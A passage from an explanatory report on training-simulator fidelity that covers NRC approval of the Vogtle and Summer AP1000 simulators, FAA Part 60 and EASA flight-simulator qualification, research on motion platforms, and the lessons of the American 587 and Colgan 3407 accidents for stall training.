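Their simulators did not qualify as plant-referenced simulators, which American rules normally require. Such a simulator must model the systems operators use from the control room, including the consoles, and work with the plant's procedures. As the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* explains, the Vogtle licence had not required a finished control-room design. Westinghouse was still testing that design with crews in a simulator, a process called integrated system validation. The tests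 showed, for example, that the alarms in abnormal conditions gave operators too much work. The formal obstacle was therefore the unfinished control-room design, which was a separate problem from the lack of plant data.

This also meant the companies wanted to examine candidates on equipment whose design was itself being tested. If a candidate missed one alarm among too many, the examiner could not easily tell whether the candidate or the alarm system was at fault. Westinghouse updated the Vogtle simulators to reduce the alarm workload before the NRC approved them.

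The companies had hoped to finish the validation in late 2014 and start examinations at Summer in May 2015. When the validation took longer, they asked the NRC for the approval that 10 CFR 55.46 requires for a simulator that does not copy its plant. The NRC suspended its first review of the Summer simulators in July 2015 because some problems needed correction or further explanation. It approved the Vogtle simulators in March 2016 and the Summer simulators in July 2016.

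### The evidence for approval

Southern Nuclear ran the steady-state, transient and malfunction tests in the 1998 simulator standard, but compared the results with the AP1000's design documents. The NRC accepted this in its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* because the standard ranks engineering analysis with a sound theoretical basis as the next-best source of reference data after measurements from the plant. However, if the designers had misjudged a valve, the simulator could contain the same mistake and still pass.

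The predictions were probably most reliable for the reactor core. Vogtle had no core load yet for its simulator to replicate, so the NRC granted an exemption that let applicants practise changing the reactor's power on a model of the predicted core. It argued that experience with other cores had shown such predictions were accurate. That experience is better evidence than agreement with the AP1000's design documents alone, because it rests on measurements, although from other reactors.

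Southern Nuclear's list of known discrepancies had 166 entries. The NRC's staff reviewed them all and sorted them as follows.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 61 |
| No effect on the examination, such as trouble printing special reports | 19 |
| No real fault found on retesting | 15 |
| Same information readily available elsewhere in the simulator | 11 |
| Still open | 60 |

The company had concluded that no single discrepancy would make the simulator unsuitable, but that 42 of them together might. These included misleading indications, excessive or missing alarms, inconsistent control rods, and systems that operators had to run by hand because the automatic controls did not work. The company fixed all 42. The standard did not require this combined assessment, but it was a sensible addition because a candidate who has to work around five small faults at once may fail for reasons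 unrelated to skill.

The NRC accepted the 60 open discrepancies partly because the simulator could support thousands of different operating tests. Examiners could avoid any scenario that a discrepancy affected, and they would try each scenario before using it. This protects candidates from known faults, but not from an error like the one at Robinson, where the expected response was wrong. Avoiding faulty scenarios can also narrow what operators practise, though this probably mattered little at Vogtle because there were so many others to choose from.

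The approval was temporary. It would lapse once Southern Nuclear had a plant-referenced simulator, and in any case before the company loaded fuel.

### What the NRC's review recommended

An NRC team later reviewed both approvals. Its report, *Charter*, recommended a new class of simulator for reactors under construction. The requirements would be much the same as for a plant-referenced simulator, except that the model could use the predicted first core. The team thought a simulator might be acceptable before the control-room validation was complete, provided it matched the design at the time and could be used to run proper examinations. The team added that a simulator would be unsuitable below some minimum level of agreement with the eventual plant, but did not specify that level.

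The team was also concerned about the interval between examination and operation. Vogtle 3 achieved its first chain reaction in March 2023 (World Nuclear News, *Vogtle 3 reaches full power*, 2023), seven years after the NRC approved the simulators. The AP1000's design changed during construction, so an operator might have passed the examination in a simulated control room that differed from the finished one. The existing rules did not require a continuing training programme until around the time of fuel loading. The team proposed that companies start one within three months of their first licence examination.

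Its other recommendations were that NRC staff should discuss simulators with companies early and inspect test results and fault lists at the simulator itself. For Vogtle and Summer, headquarters staff had sent several rounds of written questions.

### Comparison with running reactors

There appears to be no public comparison of the Vogtle simulators with the reactors after start-up. At Summer, the owners abandoned construction in July 2017, so there was no reactor to compare with. The closest evidence comes from Sanmen 1 in China, one of the first AP1000s to operate.

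MDEP's *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021), from a group of national nuclear regulators, describes two tests of natural circulation, in which the coolant pumps are off and water moves through the reactor because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Only the first AP1000 had to undergo these tests, because they were meant to provide data for checking the operator training simulator. The NRC allowed Vogtle to rely on the results from Sanmen.

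According to *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Rankin, 2019), Southern Nuclear's staff watched the tests from the Sanmen control room and reported minimal deviations from the expected results. This is encouraging, but the criterion for one test set only an upper limit. The temperature difference across the reactor vessel could not exceed the design's limiting prediction while the steam generators removed the heat. Suppose the limit was 30 °C, the measured difference was 20 °C and the simulator gave 29 °C. The plant would pass even though the simulator was 9 °C too high. The plant's pass therefore does not show that the simulator was right, although a company could use the measurements to find and correct such an error.

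Tests with deliberately misplaced control rods at Sanmen also gave power distributions consistent with predictions. But during a shutdown of Sanmen 2 from a workstation outside the control room, the valves regulating feedwater did not respond as expected, and the steam generators lost feedwater until the crew restored it. On another occasion, MDEP reports, operators lost power because the procedure they followed for a safety-related power supply was wrong. A simulator built from design documents would probably have missed the valve problem unless someone had foreseen it. These are only a few incidents, but like the valve at Robinson, they suggest that controls and procedures need checking against the real plant even when the reactor physics is well understood.

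Later AP1000 projects should be able to make that check sooner, because their simulators can start from the design of a plant that is already running. Westinghouse has chosen Vogtle 4 as the benchmark for future units, according to NucNet's *Westinghouse Sets Vogtle 4 as AP1000 Reactor Benchmark* (2026).

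## Full flight simulators and pilot training without the aircraft

An airline pilot can learn to fly a new type of airliner, and pass the test on it, entirely in a simulator. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then be a scheduled one, with passengers on board and an experienced captain supervising. Pilots train this way in a full flight simulator, aviation's version of the full-scope simulator, which reproduces the cockpit, the view outside and some of the aircraft's motion. Unlike the builders of the AP1000 simulators, its builders have records of how the real aircraft behaves, because the manufacturer flies it for many hours before any airline receives one.

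### From supplement to replacement

Large American airlines operate under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. For many years, Part 121 let them use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it. In 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added Appendix H, which let airlines do up to 100% of the required training, testing and checking in simulators, depending on the simulator's level.

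The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) later explained the change: simulators had improved, crews could practise dangerous emergencies in them safely, and airlines that used them burned less fuel and made less noise. By 2006 most major airlines did most or all of their crew training in simulators.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) forbids airline pilots to practise certain emergencies in a real aeroplane, so the simulator is now the only option for these exercises. They include wind shear near the ground, a landing with a jammed horizontal stabiliser, and an engine failure between V1 (the speed after which it is too late to stop on the runway) and V2 (the speed for a safe climb with one engine out). If a simulator misrepresents one of these, nobody will discover the error by repeating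 the exercise in the aircraft.

Appendix H applied only to Part 121 airlines. Other operators had to ask for exemptions, and the FAA found these increasingly hard to manage because each exemption had slightly different conditions. Many of the technical criteria were in advisory circulars. In October 2006 the FAA published Part 60, which brought together the requirements for all such simulators. It then postponed the rule's start to May 2008 and revised the technical appendices that month (FAA, *14 CFR Part 60*, 2008).

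Part 60 gives aviation's tolerances more legal force than the nuclear ones have, because its binding appendices contain the numbers. The FAA must normally invite public comment before it changes a tolerance. A simulator that qualified before 31 May 2016 doesn't have to meet the new tolerances as long as it still meets its original standard, unless the FAA orders a modification for safety reasons. Two simulators of the same aircraft and level may therefore have passed different tests.

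### How a Level D simulator qualifies

Part 60 grades full flight simulators from Level A to Level D, the highest. A Level A simulator earns no credit for landings. Levels C and D need an outside view at least 176° wide, while Levels A and B need only 45° for each pilot. Only Level D simulators have to pass tests of cockpit sound.

To qualify a simulator, its sponsor (the airline or training centre responsible for it) must give the FAA the manufacturer's flight-test data for the aircraft it simulates. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), also allows predictions and results from engineering simulations if the FAA finds them acceptable. For a new type of aircraft, the FAA can grant an interim qualification based on predictions that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of flight tests. This qualification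 normally expires after two years, by which time the sponsor must apply again with the final data.

The sponsor then prepares a qualification test guide, which describes how to set up and run the simulator for each required test and compares the simulator's results with the aircraft's. Engineers reproduce a manoeuvre from the flight tests at the same weight and in the same conditions, then lay one recording over the other. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) lists well over a hundred tests, including the following.

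| Test | Largest permitted difference from the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack, 20 feet of height |
| Normal climb | 3 knots of airspeed; 100 feet per minute or 5% of the rate of climb |
| Stopping on an icy runway | 200 feet or 10% of the distance |
| Response delay, Levels C and D | 100 milliseconds for instruments and motion, 120 for the outside view |

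Where a test has two limits for the same reading, the sponsor may generally use the looser one. For rate of climb, the limits are 5% and 100 feet per minute. If the aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute, 5% is 150, so the simulator may differ from the aircraft by up to 150 feet per minute. At 1,500 feet per minute, 5% is only 75, so the limit of 100 applies.

As with the AP1000 simulators, a close match to the reference data is worth less if those data are weak. For an icy runway, the FAA accepts an engineering estimate based on dry-runway stopping distances, adjusted for the loss of grip.

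Part 60 also forbids sponsors from programming a simulator so that its model is correct only at the test points. This guards against the kind of tuning described in the cooling-loop example. The rule is sensible, but the test guide alone isn't enough to enforce it, because every comparison in the guide is at a test point.

Pilots provide another check. The sponsor chooses one or more pilots qualified on the aircraft to fly all the tasks the rule lists for the simulator's level. They must confirm that the simulator handles like the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope", and note any exceptions. A pilot may notice that the simulator feels wrong in a turn no engineer tested. The check works less well for a new aircraft, because the rule then accepts a pilot qualified on an aircraft of similar size and layout. It also depends on what pilots have experienced. Few have stalled an airliner,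 and the FAA added separate requirements for stall models in 2016.

FAA staff next evaluate the simulator itself with both kinds of test. This is a stronger check than the NRC's inspections of test records. If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a statement of qualification that gives the simulator's level and any tasks it may not be used for. The completed guide, with the results that FAA staff witnessed, becomes the master test guide for later checks.

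The sponsor must repeat the objective tests every year and check the simulator's functions within the 24 hours before use. The FAA re-evaluates each simulator at intervals it sets for that simulator. Instructors record every fault they find, and nobody may use the simulator for a manoeuvre that depends on a broken part. The sponsor normally has 30 days to repair the part. A simulator automatically loses its qualification if the sponsor moves it to another location, and the FAA then decides how much of the evaluation to repeat.

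### A take-off that fails

Suppose engineers are testing a simulator's normal take-off. They compare it with the flight-test recording at a point a few seconds after the wheels leave the runway. The figures in this example are invented, but the tolerances are those in Part 60.

| Reading | Aircraft | Simulator | Difference | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 158 | 160 | +2 | 3 | Pass |
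| Pitch | 13.0° | 14.0° | +1.0° | 1.5° | Pass |
| Angle of attack | 8.0° | 7.4° | −0.6° | 1.5° | Pass |
| Height (feet) | 150 | 174 | +24 | 20 | Fail |

The simulator fails on height because small errors in its other readings, each within tolerance, combine to make it climb too steeply. In still air with the wings level, an aircraft's climb angle is its pitch minus its angle of attack. The real aircraft is climbing at 5.0° and the simulator at 6.6°, so the simulator gains roughly 8 feet more every second. If this continues, the difference will exceed the 20-foot height tolerance in under three seconds.

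The limit on response delay also differs between levels. Suppose a pilot pulls the control column and the real aircraft starts to respond 100 milliseconds later. In the simulator, the instruments respond after 190 milliseconds and the outside view after 240. The instruments are 90 milliseconds behind the aircraft and pass, but the view is 140 behind, which exceeds the limit of 120, so the simulator fails at Levels C and D. It would pass at Levels A and B, where the limit is 300 milliseconds from the movement of the control.

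### The dispute over motion

A full flight simulator usually stands on six extending legs, called a hexapod, which can move and tilt the cockpit in every direction. To imitate an airliner's acceleration along a runway, the platform moves forward briefly and tilts the cockpit nose-up, so that gravity presses the pilots into their seats. It can't simply keep accelerating forward because the legs would reach their limit almost at once. The real aircraft doesn't make this tilting movement, so engineers try to keep it too slow for pilots to notice.

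Whether all this improves training matters most to small airlines. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* (Go, 2018) explains that many of them struggle to get access to qualified simulators, because availability is limited and equipment, maintenance and travel are expensive. The FAA and the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre, therefore ran a series of experiments on whether pilots need the motion platform.

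Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Go, in *Training Value of a Fixed-Base Flight Simulator with a Dynamic Seat*, point out that pilots perceive motion through several senses, so a simulator might need to stimulate only some of them, perhaps with a moving seat in a fixed cockpit. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes a 1985 Ohio State University study in which people who felt motion only as pressure from the seat performed indistinguishably from people whose whole bodies moved.

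The best test would be a true transfer experiment, in which one group trains with motion and another without, and both then fly the real aircraft. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung found in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* that nobody had done this with a commercial airliner. Such an experiment would be expensive and disrupt training, and it could be dangerous. The Volpe researchers instead used quasi-transfer experiments, in which both groups take the final test in a simulator with its motion switched on.

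In the first study, 42 airline crews practised an engine failure on take-off in a Level C simulator of a twin-turboprop aircraft. The researchers found no differences that would matter in operation between crews who trained with the motion platform and crews who trained without it. But the simulator didn't reproduce the sideways push that pilots feel as the nose swings, which is probably the most useful motion cue in that exercise. Training with a platform that leaves out that cue may well be no better than training without a platform.

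The researchers therefore repeated the work in a Level D simulator of the Boeing 747-400 and adjusted its motion to suit the tasks. Forty 747-400 pilots flew two engine failures around take-off, an approach in shifting winds with fewer than four engines running, and a landing with a late change of runway and a vertical gust. In the final test, pilots who had trained with motion were slower to use the rudder pedals in one of the engine failures than those who had trained without it. They also held their course and speed less accurately on the approach, though they touched down more softly. Training without motion had apparently taught the other pilots to get more from their instruments and the view outside.

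All 40 pilots in the earlier experiment had already flown the real aircraft, so they knew how it should feel. A further experiment used 49 newly hired pilots and a Level D simulator of the Boeing 717. This time, those who had trained with motion controlled their airspeed better and moved the control column less. The researchers detected few other differences.

Pooling experiments has not settled the question either. A 2005 meta-analysis of seven experiments on aeroplane pilots found an average advantage for motion of 0.16 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average pilot who trained with motion would do better than about 56% of those who trained without it. AVweb reports that this result was not statistically significant. A broader meta-analysis by De Winter, Dodou and Mulder in 2012 was more favourable to motion, but the benefit appeared mainly among beginners learning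 to correct for outside disturbances such as gusts. Experienced pilots practising manoeuvres gained little. Airline training mostly involves people who can already fly, so the 2012 study is weaker evidence for motion platforms in airline simulators than its overall result suggests.

### A larger simulator at NASA

A weakness of quasi-transfer experiments is that the final test uses the same limited motion whose value is in question. Zaal and colleagues, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the FAA, reduced this problem by using NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator. It can move about ten times as far as an ordinary training simulator, so its motion is closer to that of an aircraft.

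The study used 61 general aviation pilots, none of whom had flown an airliner. Each pilot trained with no motion, with the motion of a large hexapod, with that motion halved to represent a small hexapod, or with the full motion of the NASA simulator. The pilots practised four exercises, each three to six times: a landing with a change of runway, recovery from a high-altitude stall, recovery from a steep bank, and an engine failure on take-off. After each exercise they took a test with full motion.

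The results for two of the measures pointed in opposite directions.

| Training condition | Extra stall warnings during recovery (median) | Time to press the rudder pedal after engine failure (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No motion | 1 | 1.58 s |
| Small hexapod | 1 | 1.69 s |
| Large hexapod | 0 | 1.71 s |
| Full motion | 0 | 2.05 s |

Better motion helped in the stall exercise, probably because pilots who had felt the nose rise and fall during training learned to avoid pulling up too sharply. In the engine failure, pilots who had trained with full motion took 0.47 seconds longer to react than those who had trained with none. But they didn't stray significantly further from their heading, so the delay may not have mattered much.

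The landing results were even less orderly. On average, pilots who had trained with the small hexapod landed beyond the target zone, while those who had trained with no motion or full motion landed inside it. A little motion may be worse than none, but the exercise was a poor test because only eight of the 55 pilots in the analysis had reached the required standard during training, compared with 56 of 57 in the stall exercise.

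Three of the 13 performance measures differed significantly between the groups. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 0.65 such results on average, so it is unlikely to explain all three but could easily explain one. I put the most weight on the stall result, because it was statistically the strongest of the three and almost everyone had learned the exercise properly.

### Why regulators still require motion

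When Zaal and colleagues wrote, the FAA had qualified roughly 800 training devices, and about 80% of them had platforms that moved in all six degrees of freedom. The researchers gave three reasons why motion is so common. Pilots accept a simulator more readily if it moves. Pilots also say they prefer training with motion, a finding that O'Malley (2016) describes as consistent across studies. And regulators can't test every combination of cues, so as a precaution they try to make simulators as realistic as possible.

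The FAA's justification in Part 60 describes whole-body motion as "essential in assisting the pilot to control the airplane dynamics", particularly when something outside the aircraft disturbs it. This claim fits the 2012 meta-analysis fairly well for beginners, but the Volpe experiments give little support for the idea that motion is essential in airline training.

Regulators can still reasonably require motion as a precaution. The experiments covered only a handful of exercises, and none tested pilots in a real airliner. Zaal and colleagues left open the possibility that a pilot who trains without motion may rely on habits that work in those exercises but fail in some other emergency. If a regulator wrongly drops the requirement, it may find out only through an accident. If it keeps the requirement unnecessarily, airlines waste money. That can also reduce safety if a small airline gives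 its pilots less simulator time because qualified simulators are too expensive.

The requirement is also inexact. Part 60 limits how late the platform may respond and requires checks that it still moves as it did when new, but it sets no number for how faithfully the platform must convey the aircraft's motion. The simulator's manufacturer specifies that instead. Researchers have proposed numerical criteria based on measurements of eight existing simulators. These criteria would make simulators more alike, but they describe what platforms already do, and someone would still have to show that pilots need it. The NASA experiment was the first to test the criteria, and its comparison of the two hexapods gave them some early support.

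### Europe's move to separate features

A fixed level sets requirements for all of a simulator's features together, so a training centre with an excellent cockpit and flight model but no motion platform can't get Level D credit, even for an exercise in which motion makes no difference. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, recommends instead that regulators describe each simulator feature by feature, then match the features to the training task (Doc 9625, its manual on qualifying simulators).

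Doc 9625 is guidance that countries can choose to adopt. When the FAA was writing Part 60, the lack of agreement with international standards was one of the main complaints. The agency adopted some of the international criteria and left others for later, but kept its four levels.

Europe went further in April 2026, when the European Commission adopted a change that EASA, the European aviation safety agency, had proposed in *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements*. Each device will have a "capability signature" that rates 14 features as specific (the highest rating), representative, generic or none. The regulation also translates the old levels into minimum ratings, some of which appear below. An FTD 2 is a flight training device, a simpler category that doesn't need a motion platform.

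| Feature | Level D | Level C | FTD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit layout | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Aircraft systems | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Handling away from the ground | Specific | Specific | Generic |
| Sound | Specific | Representative | Generic |
| Motion | Specific | Specific | None |
| Outside view | Specific | Representative | None |

Under the old system, an FTD 2 with an excellent outside view was still classed as an FTD 2. The signature will show the better view, and a training organisation may be able to use the device for more exercises. EASA calls this matching of devices to exercises "task-to-tool", and its *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* describes it as optional. Task-to-tool matching covers training for a new aircraft type and airlines' recurrent training.

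The approach depends on knowing which features each exercise needs, and the motion experiments show how hard that is to establish. The Commission has been cautious about the exercises where a mistake would be most dangerous. Examiners may still test wind shear and engine failures between V1 and V2 only in a full flight simulator, not in a cheaper device.

The new system will apply from 30 April 2028. Authorities can give many existing simulators an "assigned" signature without evaluating them against the new standard, and must replace the old certificates by 30 October 2029. An assigned signature will presumably provide little more information than the old level did, since it isn't based on new measurements. EASA (2026) has scheduled its first general information session for 15 December 2026, and workshops will continue through 2027. In the United States, Part 60 still used Levels A to D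 as of July 2026.

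## Flight beyond the measured data: American 587, Colgan 3407 and the 737 MAX

Manufacturers rarely have flight-test data for an airliner that has rolled past 90° or stalled deeply, because the test crew might not recover. But loss of control was the leading cause of accidents to large airliners between 1987 and 1996, and airlines wanted their pilots to practise recovering from it. They turned to simulators, which keep responding outside their validated range, although the response becomes partly guesswork and the pilot can't tell that it has.

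### The wake exercise at American Airlines

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Japan Air Lines jet and twice flew through the jet's turbulent wake. In the second encounter, the first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals fully right, left, right, left and right in under seven seconds. The tail fin broke off, and all 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

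The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found nothing wrong with the fin. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), its report, says the fin broke at about twice the highest load that engineers expected in service, while the rules required it to withstand only one and a half times that load. The investigators therefore concentrated on why the first officer had used the rudder in this way.

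A rudder swings the aircraft's nose left or right. The aircraft then slides sideways through the air, and the sideways airflow lifts one wing, so the aircraft also rolls, but only after a delay. A pilot who tries to stop a roll with the rudder may see little happen at first, then get a large roll just as he reverses the pedals. On Flight 587, the first officer's reversals built up the sideways slide until the fin failed. If he had stopped at any earlier point, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

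Between 1997 and 2000 he had attended four simulator sessions in American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. In one exercise, the instructor announced a take-off behind a heavy jet. The simulator rolled about 10° one way and then past 90° the other. To make sure it rolled that far, the software disabled the rudder and the wing surfaces that control roll until the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds. The pilots didn't know the software had disabled these controls, and instructors told them to react quickly.

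In December 2002, investigators had six pilots fly the simulator exercise using four prescribed methods, ranging from partial control wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° for every method, so using full rudder made almost no difference. In the real aircraft, full rudder at Flight 587's speed had a violent effect.

The scenario was also unrealistic for an aircraft of this size. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated the bank at 30° or less, and never at more than 60°.

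The simulator also let the pedals travel too far. At 240 knots, the A300-600 limits pedal travel to 7.9°, about 30% of the travel available on the ground. Pilots who pushed fully in the simulator got between 10.3° and 18.9°, because its software made the control cables too stretchy. A pilot used to longer travel could plausibly apply full rudder in the aircraft and believe he had applied much less.

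American told the investigators that its exercises stayed within valid simulator data and that it had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. Even if both claims were true, the wake exercise was not valid, because the software kept the pilot's inputs from having any effect during the first part of the roll.

The FAA's checks were unlikely to catch the problem. Its staff evaluated the A300 simulator on 7 September 2001, two months before the accident, but they could not check how it behaved at such extreme attitudes because manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for them. A 1995 FAA bulletin left each airline to judge whether its simulators could support these exercises.

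American received warnings about its training programme in 1997. In May, one of its own flight operations managers wrote that the simulators did not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. In August, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly praised the programme as "excellent" but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first or alone. Its training video did warn them to apply the rudder smoothly and in small amounts.

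### How much the training contributed

The NTSB concluded that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to exaggerate the danger of wakes and to learn control habits that would produce a very different response in flight, which would make it a case of negative training. Investigators could show what the exercise taught, but the first officer died in the crash, so they could not ask him what he had learned from it.

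The best evidence about the first officer comes from a captain who flew with him on a Boeing 727 in 1997. After a minor wake encounter, the first officer made rapid, alternating full rudder inputs, and he later insisted that the training programme had taught him to do so. He had attended its classes in March that year but did not have his first simulator session until November. The classes also encouraged pilots to use the rudder in upsets, so the captain's account is weaker evidence against the simulator than against the programme as a whole.

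The Board found that the probable cause was the failure of the fin under loads the first officer created by "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the design of the rudder system as the first contributing factor and elements of American's programme as the second. Of the airliners the investigators compared, the A300-600 had the lightest pedal forces at 250 knots, and a given pedal movement had twice the effect at that speed as at 165 knots. Pilots also had little general training in what a large rudder input does at high speed.

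Two of the five Board members wanted to list the training first. They argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in some 16 million hours until a pilot trained in American's programme used it. The Board's own table of incidents contradicts this. In 1991, five years before American began developing the programme, the pilots of an Interflug A310 made repeated rudder inputs during a loss of control and loaded the fin to 1.55 times the expected maximum. The training probably contributed to the accident, but pilots could overload the fin without it.

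American later changed the exercise. The instructor now puts the simulator into an unusual attitude, freezes it for discussion, and then lets the pilot recover with working controls. The Board also suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because they are less likely to teach them something false.

### Colgan 3407 and the missing stall

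A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes too large for air to flow smoothly over it. It loses lift, and the aircraft may drop its nose or roll. The pilot has to reduce the angle, normally by pushing the control column forward.

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a coming stall. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) explains that the aircraft was not yet close to stalling. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions that made the warning come earlier, which gave them a margin of 20 to 22 knots instead of the usual 5 to 7. But the captain pulled back on the column, and the wing stalled. The stick pusher then moved the column forward three times to reduce the angle of attack, and he pulled against it with forces of 41, 90 and 160 pounds. All 49 people on board and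 one person on the ground died.

The Board named the captain's response as the probable cause. It also blamed the crew for not watching their airspeed and for breaking the rule against unnecessary conversation, the captain for managing the flight poorly, and Colgan for inadequate airspeed procedures. It did not list simulators among the causes. The captain had been taught how to respond to a stall warning, and the Board attributed his doing the opposite to startle and confusion.

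The FAA later listed Colgan 3407 and American 587 among the accidents to which poor simulator fidelity, or a simulator's inability to run an exercise, might have contributed. That claim is reasonable. Practice with a realistic stall and stick pusher might have helped the Colgan captain, but nobody can know whether it would have led him to push the control column forward.

Simulators of the time were poorly suited to such practice. Most Level C and D simulators had passed a comparison with flight-test data up to the stall, but the tests mainly checked stall speed and covered little of how the aircraft handled after the stall warning. Flight tests beyond the stall can be dangerous, and their results are hard to use because small differences in starting conditions can change which way an aircraft rolls. Even a simulator that matched one recorded stall perfectly might not match the next.

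In March 2010, the FAA and the industry set up a working group on stalls. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2014), the group advised against using existing simulators for training up to or past the stall unless someone had tested and validated them for those conditions. Their roll, yaw and buffet (the shaking caused by disturbed airflow) might not resemble the aircraft's.

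After Colgan, the NTSB called for training in fully developed, unexpected stalls and for minimum standards of simulator fidelity to support it. Congress made the training compulsory in August 2010, which *Simulation Modeling Requirements for Loss-of-Control Accident Prevention of Turboprop Transport Aircraft* describes as a response to the accident. The FAA's training rule followed in November 2013 and required airlines to do this training in simulators by March 2019. The law had created demand for simulators that could reproduce a stall convincingly before the FAA had a standard for them.

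### How far a stall model must go

The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) revised Part 60 to add a standard for simulators used in full-stall training. They must now model the aircraft to at least 10° of angle of attack beyond the stall.

The result depends on where the stall begins. The rule accepts any of four signs:

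- The pilot holds the column fully back for two seconds and the nose rises no further, while the aircraft keeps descending.
- The nose drops by itself and the pilot cannot readily stop it.
- The buffet is strong enough to deter the pilot from raising the angle further.
- The stick pusher operates.

The Colgan recording shows how much this choice can matter.

| Angle of attack | What happened on Colgan 3407 |
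|---|---|
| About 8° | Stick shaker operated |
| About 14° | Wing stalled |
| About 17.5° | Stick pusher first operated |
| Within 24° | First overshoot after the stick pusher |
| About 27° | Peak, after the captain had pulled the wrong way for 30 seconds |

The NTSB supported the 10° requirement but noted that Colgan 3407 had gone 13° past the stall. A 10° range that starts at the stall, at 14°, ends at 24° and misses the flight's peak angle of attack. The FAA measured from the stick pusher instead, so its range ends at 27.5° and just includes the peak. It answered the NTSB that the range covered several seconds of wrong inputs. An instructor should not normally let an exercise continue much longer than that.

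CAE, a simulator manufacturer, argued that 10° was too much because a pilot who recovers correctly reduces the angle of attack at once, so the model would seldom need to go that far. It wanted manufacturers to be able to justify a lower limit. The FAA refused because trainees make mistakes, and the model should not end abruptly when one of them overshoots. It added that an industry guide had recommended the same range since 1986. The FAA has the better argument, since a simulator that works only for pilots who already respond correctly is of little use for training.

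Airbus and Embraer asked why the FAA treated aircraft with computerised stall protection differently from those with stick pushers. This protection normally stops the pilot from reaching a stall. The FAA answered that it can fail, as it did before the crashes of Air France 447 in 2009 and Indonesia AirAsia 8501 in 2014. Pilots must therefore practise with the protection switched off, and the simulator's model must also work in that condition.

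### Expert pilots in place of measurements

Embraer also objected to the flight tests that the rule seemed to require. A test aircraft may need a tail parachute to recover from a deep stall, and opening the parachute changes the behaviour that engineers want to measure. The FAA replied that it did not require measurements beyond the point where testing was reasonably safe. Past that point, companies may build and check the model with engineering simulations and other analysis, and an expert pilot must then judge the result in the simulator.

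A simulator must match the specific aircraft more closely before a stall than after it. Until the stall, it must reproduce that aircraft's warning signs, such as buffet or loss of stability, so that pilots learn to recognise them. After that, it only has to resemble the aircraft closely enough for pilots to practise the recovery. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft that typically rolls 10° left or 20° right in a stall. The simulator can reproduce either roll, because the exercise tests whether the pilot reduces the angle of attack before correcting the roll. With no roll at all, the exercise would be too easy because pilots would not be tempted to correct the roll first.

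This is a good reason to accept less accuracy in training, but not in simulated evidence, such as a prediction of how much height the aircraft loses in a stall. An expert may recognize a simulated roll as typical, but can hardly certify its size to within a few degrees.

Dassault, another manufacturer, warned that extrapolating from partial flight-test data could make a simulator behave very differently from the real aircraft. This is the most serious objection to the FAA's approach. The FAA assumes that the correct recovery is the same however the aircraft rolls, and if that is true, errors in the simulated roll matter less. A model that recovers too easily is a bigger problem, because pilots might learn to push forward too gently or too briefly.

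The FAA based its confidence partly on a 2014 study in which its own researchers and others compared several stall models in a simulator. They found that models built by outside companies without full flight-test data could support stall training if an expert pilot evaluated them thoroughly. The study is useful evidence about what pilots can practise, but like the motion experiments, it did not test whether the training transfers to a real airliner.

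Much therefore depends on the experts. The final rule tightened the qualifications they need, though the FAA may make an exception if a company can't find a suitable pilot. The expert may also assess the model on its developer's engineering simulator, provided that tests show the training simulator runs it correctly. Scarce experts then don't have to visit every device, but one person's mistake could spread to every simulator that uses the model.

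Several airlines asked whether the data had to come from the aircraft's manufacturer. The FAA said no, because some manufacturers no longer exist or do not support simulators, and a monopoly on the data could be expensive. It agreed with Boeing that flight-test data were generally preferable but did not require them.

### Bringing in the existing simulators

The FAA made an exception to the rule that older simulators keep their original standard. Its directive covered five kinds of training: full stalls, recovery from upsets, icing, gusty crosswinds, and bounced landings. From 12 March 2019, an older simulator had to qualify for each of these tasks before it could be used for that task in an approved training programme. A company that did not want to offer stall training did not have to qualify its simulator for it. The FAA estimated that the modifications needed for the new training would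 cost $72.7 million and expected simulator owners to recover the money through rental fees.

The directive's requirements for older simulators are weaker than those the FAA first proposed. These simulators' data packages might contain no measurements of stalls at cruising altitude or in a turn, so the FAA dropped the numerical tests for those stalls. The simulators must still model them, and an expert pilot must still assess how they do so. Expert judgement therefore substitutes for data missing from old records as well as data too dangerous to collect. It is easier to defend in the second case, because some of the data missing from old records might have been safe to collect.

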